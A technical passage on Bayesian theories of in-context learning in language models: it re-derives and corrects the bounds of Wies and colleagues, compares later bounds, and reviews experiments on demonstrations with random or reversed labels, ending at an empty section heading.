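Suppose the demonstrations are independent draws from the true task θ*, with their labels as θ* generates them. The first step is to split the likelihood of the prompt into factors. By approximate independence, p_θ(prompt) equals the product of the factors p_θ(x_i y_i ⏎), up to a factor of c₁ per demonstration in either direction. The delimiter is an extra token with a probability between c₂ and 1, so

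c₂ p_θ(x_i, y_i) ≤ p_θ(x_i y_i ⏎) ≤ p_θ(x_i, y_i).

(The paper prints c₂ on the wrong side here, but the rest of the proof uses the correct inequality.) Now take the worst case, in which all of these factors favour a rival θ:

ln [p_θ(prompt) / p_θ*(prompt)] ≤ Σ_i ln [p_θ(x_i, y_i) / p_θ*(x_i, y_i)] + k ln(1/(c₁²c₂)).

The last term allows for the artificial way the prompt joins its demonstrations. Wies and colleagues use a larger term, 4k ln(1/(c₁c₂)), which also allows for flipped labels.

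Each term of the sum has an average of −KL(θ* ‖ θ), written KL from here on. A run of unlucky demonstrations could still favour the rival. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this. It says that the average of many independent quantities is unlikely to stray far from its expected value if each quantity stays within a fixed range. Every token has a probability between c₂ and 1 under both tasks, so the log ratio for T tokens lies between −T ln(1/c₂) and T ln(1/c₂). The chance that the observed average is above −KL/2 is therefore at most

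exp(−k KL² / (8T² ln²(1/c₂))).

This is at most δ once k reaches 8T² ln²(1/c₂) ln(1/δ) / KL². The paper has 16 instead of 8 for no apparent reason.

With the bad luck under control, half of the KL divergence is left to pay for the allowance:

p_θ(prompt) / p_θ*(prompt) < exp(−(k/2) [KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂))]).

This is Lemma 1 of the paper. If the KL divergence is more than 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), the rival's relative likelihood shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. To push it below some small value ε̃, k must also be at least

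2 ln(1/ε̃) / (KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂))),

and the lemma takes the larger of the two numbers.

The lemma covers one rival at a time, but the prediction depends on all of them. Being confident about all M − 1 rivals together requires dividing δ by M − 1, a step the published proof skips. Adding it only replaces ln(1/δ) with ln((M − 1)/δ).

### From the right task to the right label

The prompt has to make the rivals negligible for the test input too. A rival that fits the demonstrations poorly could recover if the test review were far more probable under it than under θ*. Under θ*, the review might have a probability as low as c₂^T, so the proof of Theorem 1 requires every rival's relative likelihood to be below

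ε̃ = Δ c₁² c₂^T c₃ / 5,

where Δ is the margin under θ* between the best label y and a competing label ỹ. This value is tiny, but k depends only on its logarithm.

Even with the rivals out of the way, the prompt can affect the label, because passages from the same task are only approximately independent. Applying the bounds on c₁ to both labels and to the test input gives

p_θ*(y | prompt, x) − p_θ*(ỹ | prompt, x) ≥ c₁² p_θ*(y | x) − p_θ*(ỹ | x) ≥ Δ − (1 − c₁²)

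whenever the middle expression is positive. Theorem 1 then subtracts up to half of the original margin for the rivals that remain:

margin after the prompt > Δ/2 − (1 − c₁²).

The published proof reaches this result through an equation with a sign error, which makes one loss of margin look like a gain. The inequality above gives the same result wherever the bound is positive, so the theorem still holds. For task A, with a margin of 0.8 and a c₁ of 0.9, the guaranteed margin is 0.4 − 0.19 = 0.21, so the correct label still ranks first.

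Theorem 2 turns this into a bound on the loss of an imperfect model. Let η be the pretraining error, defined as the maximum difference between the probabilities that the model and the mixture assign to any token. The proof splits the test inputs by their margins.

If an input's margin is at least 8η, the model makes the same choice as the best possible classifier. The theorem assumes that margins are never smaller than 4(1 − c₁²), so the loss of 1 − c₁² removes at most a quarter of the margin. More than a quarter, and therefore more than 2η, is left after the prompt. The model's probabilities for the two labels each differ from the mixture's by less than η, so it ranks the labels in the same order as the mixture.

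If the margin is below 8η, the model may choose ỹ instead of y. But then the two labels are nearly equally likely to be correct, so the choice adds less than 8η to the loss. Pretraining the model until η is ε/8 keeps the excess loss within ε.

With c₁ = 0.9, the margin assumption requires every margin to be at least 0.76, so this second group is empty for any ε below 0.76. A pretraining error below 0.095 is then enough to reach the Bayes error exactly, however small ε is. This removes the conflict with the stricter definition of efficiency over ε, but the conflict over δ remains because the number of documents can still grow polynomially in 1/δ.

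It also shows how strong the assumption is, because the assumption must hold for every input of every task. A single film review that readers could fairly label either way would violate it.

### Working out the bound

Take c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0.01, demonstrations of 20 tokens, a KL divergence of 50 nats from the nearest rival and a failure probability of 0.05. The paper's formula gives

k > 16 × 20² × (ln 100)² × ln 20 / 50² ≈ 163.

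The other condition, on ε̃, is much easier to meet. With a thousand equally common tasks and a margin of 0.76, it requires 17 demonstrations. The prior has little effect on this number. Even if the rarest task made up only one in 10³⁹⁰ of the documents, the condition would require no more than 163 demonstrations.

Wies and colleagues note in their introduction that in-context learning often needs few examples. To see how much of the gap between this and their bound comes from the proof and how much from the assumptions, one can redo the calculation with the same constants, the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality and the smaller allowance for correct labels. It also helps to choose how much of the KL divergence to reserve for chance variation in the examples, instead of always reserving half.

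| Calculation | One rival | 999 rivals at once |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the paper | 163 | 538 |
| With 8 in place of 16 | 82 | 269 |
| Smaller allowance, best split of the KL divergence | 30 | 87 |

The proof's bookkeeping therefore accounts for a factor of five or six. Thirty demonstrations would be a long prompt but not an absurd one.

Longer demonstrations reduce the number needed only if the extra text is more informative per token than the rest. Doubling both T and the KL divergence leaves the number at 163, since the formula depends on their ratio. Doubling T alone raises it to 651. As in the theorem of Xie and colleagues, longer demonstrations do help meet the threshold. For Lemma 1, the threshold is 37.7 nats with these constants, which takes at least 16 tokens at 2.5 nats each.

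The paper is inconsistent about this threshold. Lemma 1 requires a KL divergence above 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), but Theorem 2, which depends on the lemma, requires only ln(1/(c₁c₂)), or 4.7 nats. The mismatch is in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version. At 20 nats, the condition of Theorem 2 holds, but the lemma's bound is useless because it grows with every demonstration. The proof as written therefore supports only the higher threshold. But with correct labels, the smaller allowance is 4.8 nats, and a long enough prompt can overcome any rival farther away than that. So the condition in Theorem 2 is almost right for this case, although the paper doesn't prove it.

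A floor of 0.01 also requires a vocabulary of fewer than 100 tokens, because the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1. That is realistic if each token is a single character. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor has to be below 0.00002, which raises the threshold in Lemma 1 to at least 87 nats.

The margin requirement may be the hardest to satisfy. Task A passes with a margin of 0.8, but if 15% of its labels went against its convention instead of 10%, its margin would be 0.7 and the theorem would not apply. A margin cannot exceed 1, so 4(1 − c₁²) cannot either, and c₁ must be at least √0.75, about 0.87. This means that within a task, no passage may make the next one more than about 15% more likely. Ordinary prose routinely violates this condition. For example, a story that introduces Ebenezer Scrooge in one paragraph makes his name many times more likely in the next.

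The NeurIPS version adds a lemma that eases the margin requirement. The lemma replaces the fixed half in Theorem 1 with a fraction that depends on c₁ and the smallest margin. This guarantees a positive margin after the prompt whenever the original margin is above 1 − c₁². With c₁ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.19 instead of 0.76. Theorem 2 still states the stronger condition.

Wies and colleagues themselves mention another idealisation, that the pretraining distribution is exactly a mixture of the tasks people later want done. Real pretraining data are noisy and imperfect. They leave open how a model's size affects the number of demonstrations it needs, how models learn tasks that were absent from pretraining, and how to account for the order of the demonstrations. The preprint has no limitations paragraph and includes only the first two of these questions.

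### Later bounds

The threshold on the KL divergence disappears if the demonstrations are exactly independent within each task. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, make that assumption and require only that the divergence between any two tasks be above zero. For a long enough prompt, the prediction error is then at most

βe^(−αk) + ε_M,

where α depends on the closest rival, and ε_M is the error left over from pretraining. This covers tasks A and B, which are only 1.76 nats apart and therefore fail the condition in Lemma 1. But the theorem does not say how long is long enough.

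Tong and colleagues also add instructions to the theory. An instruction that appears once at the top of a prompt contributes a single factor to the likelihood ratio, however many demonstrations follow. If it favoured B over A by 10 nats, six correct demonstrations would outweigh it on average. Copying the same instruction into every demonstration changes nothing, because in their model the copies are not independent evidence. Instructions that vary between demonstrations can shift the ratio further each time, and the outcome then depends on whether the evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the evidence from the instructions.

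They extend this to instructions that never accompanied the task in pretraining, which the floor c₂ would rule out. Their example is the Indian English use of "revert" to mean "reply", when a model may have seen the word mainly in code, where it means "undo". Bayes' rule gives no answer for a prompt with probability zero under the intended task, so Tong and colleagues assume that the likelihood ratio extends smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones. The result holds only for a model that extrapolates roughly this way, which the pretraining distribution alone cannot guarantee.

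The token floor is responsible for much of the waste in the original bound. It makes Hoeffding's inequality allow for log ratios as large as T ln(1/c₂), or 92 nats in the example above, even if the actual ratios never come close. The effect is extreme for A and B, where the words of the review cancel and each demonstration is worth 2.2 nats one way or the other. Suppose that the two tasks are equally common and that there is no delimiter cost at all. With the range that the floor allows, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 16,000 correct demonstrations to make A more likely than B with 95% probability. An exact calculation gives five. (Here "correct" means that A generated the labels, so 10% of them still go against its convention.)

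Wakayama and Suzuki replace the floor with a condition on how widely the log ratio really varies. Rare large values are acceptable as long as their probability falls off fast enough. In the exponential bound described earlier, the rate is

C = D² / (8(ν² + bD/2)),

where D is the average evidence per example against a wrong type, ν measures the typical spread of that evidence and b limits its extremes. They prove the theorem for regression with squared loss, but one can put the numbers for A and B into the same formula. This gives a rate of 0.08, and e^(−Ck) falls below 0.05 after 38 demonstrations.

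Other bounds need no floor or threshold, because they rest on a simple property of mixtures. The probability of a prompt under the mixture is at least the contribution of the true task:

p(prompt) ≥ π(θ*) p_θ*(prompt).

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss on the prompt exceeds that of the true task by at most ln(1/π(θ*)). With a thousand equally common tasks, not knowing the task adds at most 6.9 nats to the loss over the whole prompt, however long it is. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a perfectly pretrained model, whose average excess loss after k examples is at most ln(1/π(θ*))/k. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) has a similar term for documents generated by a mixture of transformers. With enough pretraining documents, the remaining error per token is about the logarithm of the number of transformers, divided by the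 document's length.

An average over the whole prompt is not quite what a user needs, since the only prediction that matters comes at the end. The second theorem in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* deals with the posterior after all k examples. In expectation, the divergence between the tasks that hold the posterior weight and the true task is at most

((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ln(1/π(θ*)) / k,

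plus a term of order (ln k)/k. The divergence here is a Rényi divergence, which uses the average of the likelihood ratio raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1 instead of the average of its logarithm. The theorem allows any dependence between successive examples and a continuous range of tasks, for which a floor on every prior would be impossible. In exchange, the error bound falls as 1/k, apart from the logarithm, and no longer exponentially.

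Averages of this kind can give much tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality. With ρ = ½, the quantity to average for A and B is the square root of B's likelihood ratio over A. It is ⅓ for a label that follows A's convention and 3 for one that goes against it, so its average is 0.9/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 per demonstration. The chance that B is at least as likely as A after k demonstrations is therefore at most 0.6^k. This bound drops below 5% at the sixth demonstration, one more than the exact answer.

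The prior matters much more in these bounds than in the calculation of 163. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* compares pretraining distributions in which unusual tasks are very rare with heavy-tailed ones, in which they are more common. In experiments with linear regression, transformers pretrained on heavy-tailed distributions did better on tasks far from the typical ones and worse on tasks close to them. The advantage shrank when there were few pretraining tasks. A separate theorem in the paper predicts this, because a heavy-tailed distribution takes more tasks to learn.

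*Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports exact counts of how many demonstrations it took to single out a task in a small artificial setting. The set of possible concepts was finite, so a computer could check each one against the demonstrations so far. In 47 of 48 test cases, only the right concept was left after 100 demonstrations, and 200 were enough in all 48. The number needed varied considerably with the type of concept and the particular demonstrations. These counts are closer to 163 than to the number of demonstrations in an everyday few-shot prompt, but ruling out every other concept is a stricter requirement than predicting well. A model can label most new inputs correctly while several concepts are still possible, if those concepts agree on most inputs.

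The remaining assumption is that pretraining brings the model close to the mixture on every text. Wakayama and Suzuki don't need it, because they bound the Bayes gap of a simplified transformer only on average over prompts like those in pretraining. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumption as hard to verify and try to derive it for transformers. They split the prediction error into a pretraining error and the "ambiguity" of the prompt, which is the posterior weight of all tasks other than the most likely one. Demonstrations reduce the ambiguity exponentially under assumptions that include each demonstration alone making the intended task the most likely.

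Their bound on the pretraining error, for N documents of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, is of the order of

V^(n+2) / (Nn)^(1/4),

plus a smaller term. For a language with just two tokens and documents ten tokens long, and with the unknown constant set to 1, the main term falls below 1 only after some 280 trillion tokens of pretraining. The bound is a worst case, and real models surely need far less. But it shows how much the first assumption of Wies and colleagues takes for granted.

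## Why the same theorem tolerates wrong labels, and when it stops doing so

Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 of Wies and colleagues each state that the result "still holds when the labels in p are randomly flipped", where p is the prompt. The paper gives no flip rate or rule for choosing the wrong labels, and the proof needs neither because it never uses the randomness of the flips. It assumes that every label is as misleading as possible and requires the true task to win anyway, so the guarantee covers almost any choice of labels but very few mixtures of tasks.

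### Restoring the labels

The proof compares the prompt with an imaginary version that has the original labels, the ones the true task θ* generated. Let y_i be the original label of review x_i, and y_i′ the label that appears in the prompt. The review is the same in both versions, so under any task θ,

p_θ(x_i, y_i′) / p_θ(x_i, y_i) = p_θ(y_i′ | x_i) / p_θ(y_i | x_i).

Both probabilities on the right-hand side lie between the token floor c₂ and 1, so their ratio lies between c₂ and 1/c₂. With a floor of 0.01, changing a label makes a demonstration at most 100 times more or less probable.

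Flipping a label can both raise the demonstration's probability under a rival task and lower it under θ*, so one flip can move the log likelihood ratio by up to 2 ln(1/c₂), or 9.2 nats. Some pairs of tasks come close to the worst case for their floor. In the film-review example, the lowest label probability is 0.1, and a floor at that value would give a bound of 4.6 nats. Flipping a label there takes the evidence from ln 9 in favour of task A to ln 9 in favour of task B, a change of 4.4 nats.

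Let r be the share of demonstrations whose labels somebody has changed. Adding this cost to the others in the proof gives

ln [p_θ(prompt) / p_θ*(prompt)] ≤ Σ_i ln [p_θ(x_i, y_i) / p_θ*(x_i, y_i)] + k[2 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) + 2r ln(1/c₂)].

The sum on the right contains only original labels. These are independent draws from θ*, so each term still has mean −KL and Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. The flips appear only in the last term. Wies and colleagues set r to 1 and round the bracket up to 4 ln(1/(c₁c₂)). They reserve half of the KL divergence for random deviation, so the other half must exceed this bound, which gives the condition KL > 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)).

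The flips therefore don't need to be random. The lemma would still hold if someone read the whole prompt, studied the model and picked the most damaging label for every review, or if all the labels were reversed. But the reviews must still be independent draws from θ*, so the lemma doesn't cover someone who chooses misleading reviews.

Wrong labels don't affect the second half of the argument, which goes from the right task to the right label, because approximate independence applies to any two passages, including wrongly labelled ones. The guaranteed margin for task A is therefore 0.21 whether the demonstrations are all correct or all wrong.

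### The threshold at different flip rates

Wies and colleagues state a threshold only for the worst case, but their steps also give one for any share of flipped labels:

KL > 4 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) + 4r ln(1/c₂).

With no flips, the requirement is about half the published one. It can be lower still, because the proof charges for the delimiter under both tasks when only one charge is necessary, and because a long enough prompt makes the reserve for bad luck as small as one likes. Counting each cost once and dropping the reserve leaves

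KL > 2 ln(1/c₁) + (1 + 2r) ln(1/c₂).

If the demonstrations are exactly independent and the delimiter costs nothing, only 2r ln(1/c₂) remains. With c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.01, the thresholds in nats are:

| Share of labels flipped | Steps of the published proof | Each cost counted once, long prompt | Independent demonstrations, no delimiter cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 25% | 23.4 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
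| 50% | 28.1 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 37.3 | 14.0 | 9.2 |

(The published condition comes to 37.7 instead of 37.3 because of the rounding.)

Once a pair of tasks is well above the threshold, wrong labels raise the required number of demonstrations only moderately. In the earlier example, with a KL divergence of 50 nats and demonstrations of 20 tokens, the tighter calculation gave 30 demonstrations against one rival when all the labels were correct. That number rises to 33 if a quarter of the labels are flipped, 36 if half are, and 45 if all are. The paper's own formula gives 163 in every case, because it already allows for every label being wrong.

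These figures assume that a label is a single token, as Wies and colleagues do. But a probability floor of 0.01 only suits a vocabulary of single characters, and "positive" and "negative" have eight letters each, so swapping one for the other could reduce the evidence for the right task by 74 nats. A typical language model's vocabulary has a single token for each word, but its floor is much lower, so the swap could still reduce the evidence by at least 21 nats. Both numbers are needlessly pessimistic if the wrong labels come from the task's usual set, because the proof could use a separate floor for those labels in the label position. If neither word's probability ever falls below 0.1 there, a swap reduces the evidence by at most 4.6 nats.

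Zhang and colleagues make the same substitution of original labels in their theorem on wrong pairings. They assume exact independence and leave out delimiters, so their condition, KL > 2 ln(1/c₀), gives the bottom right entry of the table when their floor c₀ is 0.01. The square root in their error bound seems to appear only because their proof uses a weak form of Hoeffding's inequality. With the standard form, the same argument gives an error that falls exponentially in the number of demonstrations rather than in its square root.

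Their handling of pretraining error is a more serious weakness. For correctly labelled prompts, they assume that no prompt is more than κ times as common in use as in pretraining, which lets them carry over an average error measured on pretraining text. For wrongly labelled prompts, they use the pretraining average as the bound without that assumption. But these prompts can be extremely rare in pretraining. If the mixture contains A but not B, the labels alone can make a prompt with eight reversed labels 43 million times as common in use as in pretraining. A model could have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong on such prompts. Wies and colleagues avoid this problem only by assuming that the model is accurate on every possible text.

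### Demonstrations that are too short

Each token can contribute at most ln(1/c₂) to the log likelihood ratio, so the KL divergence of a demonstration with T tokens, counting the label, is below T ln(1/c₂). The published threshold is at least 8 ln(1/c₂), whatever the value of c₁. Demonstrations of eight tokens or fewer, such as "The acting was superb. // positive" (about seven tokens), therefore never reach it, however different the tasks are.

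Nine tokens would be enough only if nearly every token were almost certain under the true task and almost impossible under the rival. The probability floor prevents this. With an alphabet of 30 characters and a floor of 0.01, no character can have a probability above 0.71, and the divergence per character is at most 3.0 nats. Reaching 37.7 nats therefore takes at least 13 characters.

This limit comes more from loose constants than from wrong labels. Counting each penalty once lowers the minimum demonstration length from nine tokens to four, even with every label flipped, and Zhang and colleagues' condition lowers it to three. A prompt with short demonstrations may therefore tolerate wrong labels, although Lemma 1 cannot prove it.

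### Rivals that differ only in their labels

The other main limit, which better constants don't remove, is that the theorem never covers a mixture containing both a task and its reversed version. When two tasks have the same input distribution and differ only in their one-token label, everything else cancels out of the likelihood ratio, so the KL divergence between them is below ln(1/c₂), less than an eighth of the published threshold. The looser condition of Zhang and colleagues excludes such a mixture too.

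No valid theorem could cover this pair if all the labels may be wrong. Swapping every label in a prompt generated by A gives a prompt with exactly the same distribution as a correctly labelled prompt from B. If a theorem guaranteed that the swapped prompt leads to A, it would also guarantee that correct demonstrations of B lead to A, and nobody could prompt the model to do B.

Partial flipping is different. With exactly independent demonstrations and no delimiter cost, the true task wins in the long run as long as

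r < KL / (2 ln(1/c₂)).

For two tasks that differ only in a one-token label, the right-hand side is always below one half. With a floor of 0.1 for the labels, it is 0.38 for A and B. The exact break-even point for labels generated by A and then flipped is 0.5, so the worst-case argument still covers most of the range of tolerable flip rates. The larger loss comes from the allowances for delimiters and dependence, which leave Lemma 1 with no guarantee for this pair at any flip rate.

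In a footnote to Theorem 1 in the NeurIPS version of the paper, Wies and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that the theorem gives "label-insensitive results" but also predicts sensitivity to labels when labels are the main thing that separates the tasks, as measured by the KL divergence. The March 2023 preprint has the same lemma and theorem but not the footnote. "Predicts" is too strong, because nothing follows from the theorem when the divergence is below the threshold. The sensitivity of A and B follows from the separate swapping argument above.

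The footnote does point to what the condition requires of the mixture. The KL divergence between two tasks splits into a part from the inputs and a part from the labels:

KL = KL_inputs + KL_labels.

The second term is the average divergence between the two label distributions for the same input, and it is below ln(1/c₂). With the constants used here, a rival must be at least 37.7 nats away, and the label can provide at most 4.6 nats. The inputs, including their format, must therefore provide at least 33. So the theorem holds with wrong labels only where the model could recognise the task without any labels.

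A shorter argument makes this explicit. Instead of restoring the original labels, one can ignore them. Whatever label appears in the prompt, it favours the rival by at most ln(1/c₂). If the demonstrations are independent and delimiters cost nothing, the true task therefore wins in the long run whenever

KL_inputs > ln(1/c₂).

This condition is weaker than that of Zhang and colleagues and does not involve the original labels. Any rival that meets their condition also meets this one, because at most half of the divergence they require can come from the label.

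### A reversed task that nobody wrote down

Reversed tasks can be hard to spot in a mixture. Few websites label good films "negative", but B may still have more than a tiny weight, because a document can set its own convention. In one survey, 1 might mean "excellent" and 5 "terrible", while another survey reverses the scale. A reader has to work out from the first few answers which scale applies.

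Suppose a pretraining task consists of such documents, half using A's convention and half B's. Before any demonstrations, the conventional label for a new review has a probability of 50%. After a single demonstration that follows A's convention, the probability rises to 82%, a far bigger change than approximate independence allows. Splitting the task in two, one for each convention, fixes this, but the mixture then contains a task and its reversed version. That violates the KL condition, so the theorem still excludes these documents.

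There is some evidence that real models have learned from such material. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment by Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as "animal", vegetables as "sport", and so on. Few documents are likely to use this particular code. Xie and Min suggest that pretraining teaches general operations such as swapping and permuting, which a model can combine with categories it knows. If so, "sentiment, with the labels swapped" could have a noticeable weight in a model's mixture even if no document labelled film reviews that way. The prior odds, which the earlier example set at 99 to 1, would then be hard to estimate by searching a corpus.

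Real models show signs of such a rival. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that when all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, models followed the wrong mapping increasingly often as demonstrations were added. However, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels.

### Why failing the condition doesn't prove fragility

The condition in Lemma 1 is sufficient for tolerance but not necessary, and the same is true of the distinguishability condition of Xie and colleagues. The film-review mixture provides a counterexample with wrong labels. If task C, the laboratory reports, gives each label a probability of 50%, it is only about 3.4 nats from A. That is less than any of the non-zero thresholds in the first two columns of the table, and less than the 4.6 nats that Zhang and colleagues would require even with a floor of 0.1. Yet the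 earlier calculation showed that A stays far ahead of C even when all eight labels are wrong.

The bounds also ignore how the wrong labels are distributed, which matters a great deal when a task has more than two possible labels. Suppose a task has five labels in a fixed order. Each example has its conventional label 90% of the time, and the other four labels share the remaining 10% equally. The mixture also contains four rival tasks with the same inputs, which shift every label by one, two, three or four places. Suppose 60% of the labels in a prompt are wrong.

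If the wrong labels are spread evenly, each rival task fits only 15% of the demonstrations, while the true task fits 40%. A label that fits neither of two tasks is equally probable under both, and a label that fits just one raises that task's log-likelihood relative to the other by ln 36, or about 3.6 nats. The true task therefore gains an average of 0.9 nats over each rival per demonstration, even though most of the labels are wrong. But if the wrong labels are all shifted by one place, the matching rival fits 60% of the demonstrations and gains an average of 0.7 nats over the true task. A rival overtakes the true task only when more than 80% of the labels are wrong if the errors are spread evenly, but when more than 50% are wrong if the shift is consistent. Lemma 1 covers neither case, because the tasks share their inputs, and its allowance for wrong labels would be the same in both cases.

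*Learning to grok* (2024) may give an example of the scattered case. It trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Each task is a rule for computing one number from two others, so a demonstration has only three numbers, and the tasks differ only in the answer. Both facts put these tasks outside Lemma 1. Even so, with a long prompt, a four-layer model was highly robust to corruption of about 40% of the labels. When there are many possible answers, a randomly corrupted one rarely agrees with any particular rival rule, which would explain why an ideal predictor could ignore it.

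In the same experiment, corrupted labels easily overwhelmed a two-layer model, which lacked the deeper model's resilience even when only one label was wrong. No property of the mixture can explain this difference, because an ideal predictor for the mixture would behave the same way whatever the network's depth. Whether a trained model tolerates wrong labels therefore depends partly on how well it approximates that predictor on such prompts.

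The high thresholds come from the floor c₂, but a theorem about wrong labels can't simply drop it. Tong and colleagues do without a floor when the demonstrations are correct. They define a task as giving each input exactly one possible label, so a single wrong label would rule out the true task. Their argument about correct demonstrations doesn't depend on this definition and would also work for noisy labels such as A's.

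## Language models shown random or reversed labels

Nobody knows the pretraining mixture of a real language model, so we can only learn by experiment how such a model treats wrong labels. The first large experiment found that random labels did almost no harm to performance. Later experiments with other tasks, larger models and finer measurements found considerably more harm, and some models followed reversed labels.

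### The first results on random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They ran each model with two methods and counted each combination as a separate model, for twelve in total. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the review, while the channel method compares the probabilities of the review given each label.

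The 26 datasets included classification tasks, such as hate speech detection, and multiple-choice questions. Given 16 demonstrations, nearly all the models scored 0 to 5 points lower with random labels than with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Classification was scored by macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The models generally still did better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none.

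Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points for the direct method but by at most 2 for the channel method, presumably because the channel method never has to produce a label. Task recognition predicts this pattern when the rest of the prompt already distinguishes the task from the alternatives, as it did when the alternative was task C, with its laboratory reports.

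Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a GPT-2 model with extra training in how to use demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification. The theory suggests that GPT-J lost less on multiple choice because those questions have several wrong answers and no rule for choosing among them, so wrong answers don't point to a rival task. In classification with two labels, making every label wrong reverses them, and the reversed labels may match another task.

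If the pretraining mixture includes a reversed sentiment task, these models gave it very little weight. In the earlier example, where the ordinary task A was 99 times as common as its reversal B, 16 reversed labels would have cut accuracy to 10%. If the 16 labels were instead chosen by coin toss, ten or more would be wrong in 23% of prompts, which is enough for B to overtake A, and average accuracy would fall by 18 points. A loss of only two or three points means that the reversed task was far rarer than one in a hundred, or that each label was much weaker evidence than in the example.

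Another explanation is that some of the models could hardly do the tasks. If a model is already guessing, wrong labels won't make it less accurate. With the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels.

### Averages that hide large losses

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment with the direct method, plain accuracy and 17 classification datasets. They fitted a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changed:

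accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct).

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive the model is to wrong labels. It averaged 0.309 in their set-up, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. In a task with two labels, about half of random labels are wrong, so using them would lower accuracy by about 15 points.

The slope varied widely between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J did up to 80 points worse with all labels wrong than with all labels right. Tasks with slopes below 0.1 were mostly ones that the models could barely do even with correct labels, which supports the less interesting explanation of the earlier result.

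Part of the hate speech loss may come from how often each label appears rather than from how inputs and labels are paired. If nine out of ten posts are harmless, a prompt with every label wrong marks nine out of ten as hateful, and a model could learn that "hateful" is the usual answer. Yoo and colleagues checked this on datasets with unequal classes by choosing equal numbers of demonstrations from each class. Sensitivity fell, but the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX, so the pairing mattered too.

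They also looked at how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

If a model scores 60% with no demonstrations, 75% with random labels and 80% with correct ones, the ratio is 0.25, meaning that random labels lose a quarter of the benefit of correct demonstrations. A more detailed task description in the prompt lowered both this ratio and the slope. This is consistent with task recognition, because the description already helps identify the task, leaving less for the labels to add. The channel method and a correction for the model's bias towards particular labels also lowered the slope, while using more demonstrations raised it.

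Across five models from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters, sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off. Yoo and colleagues had suspected instead that a larger model might use its greater prior knowledge to resist wrong labels.

### Separating recognition from learning

With correct labels, a model can benefit both from recognising a familiar task and from learning which label goes with which input. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the two separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. To isolate recognition, they used random labels, which carry no information about the pairing. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with abstract symbols such as 0 and 1 and removed the task description. They reassigned the symbols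 to classes for every prompt, because the models turned out to associate even "0" with "negative".

Accuracy with random labels barely changed with larger models or longer prompts. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with model size and the number of demonstrations, but only among the larger models. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones. Accuracy rose less steeply on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

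The random-label results fit task recognition well. Whether the abstract-label results count against it depends on what one means by the term. Pan and colleagues define recognition as using the inputs and the labels but not which label goes with which input:

p(y | x_test, pairs) = p(y | x_test, set of inputs, set of labels).

Under the Bayesian theory, however, an ideal predictor for the mixture of A and B uses the pairing of inputs with labels to tell them apart, and it recognises B from reversed labels without learning anything new. Pan and colleagues accept that a model might handle abstract labels similarly, by mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, and that this would be an advanced form of recognition.

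On that reading, abstract labels should need more demonstrations. Suppose a model knows 1,000 ways to sort short texts into two equal groups, and each group could be labeled 0 or 1. That makes 2,000 possible tasks. If the labels contain no errors, each demonstration should rule out about half of the remaining tasks, so finding the right one takes about eleven demonstrations. The model could then do well with 16 demonstrations without learning a new relation. The experiment can't distinguish this from learning a new relation, because the classes were familiar, such as positive and negative.

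Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed the two abilities through pretraining and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model was at in-context learning. Combining two small models to use both abilities gave better results than one model with more than twice the parameters. An ideal predictor would have no such conflict, since it gets all its predictions from a single posterior. If networks do approximate that predictor, the competition must come from how they learn to do so.

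### Changes that accuracy misses

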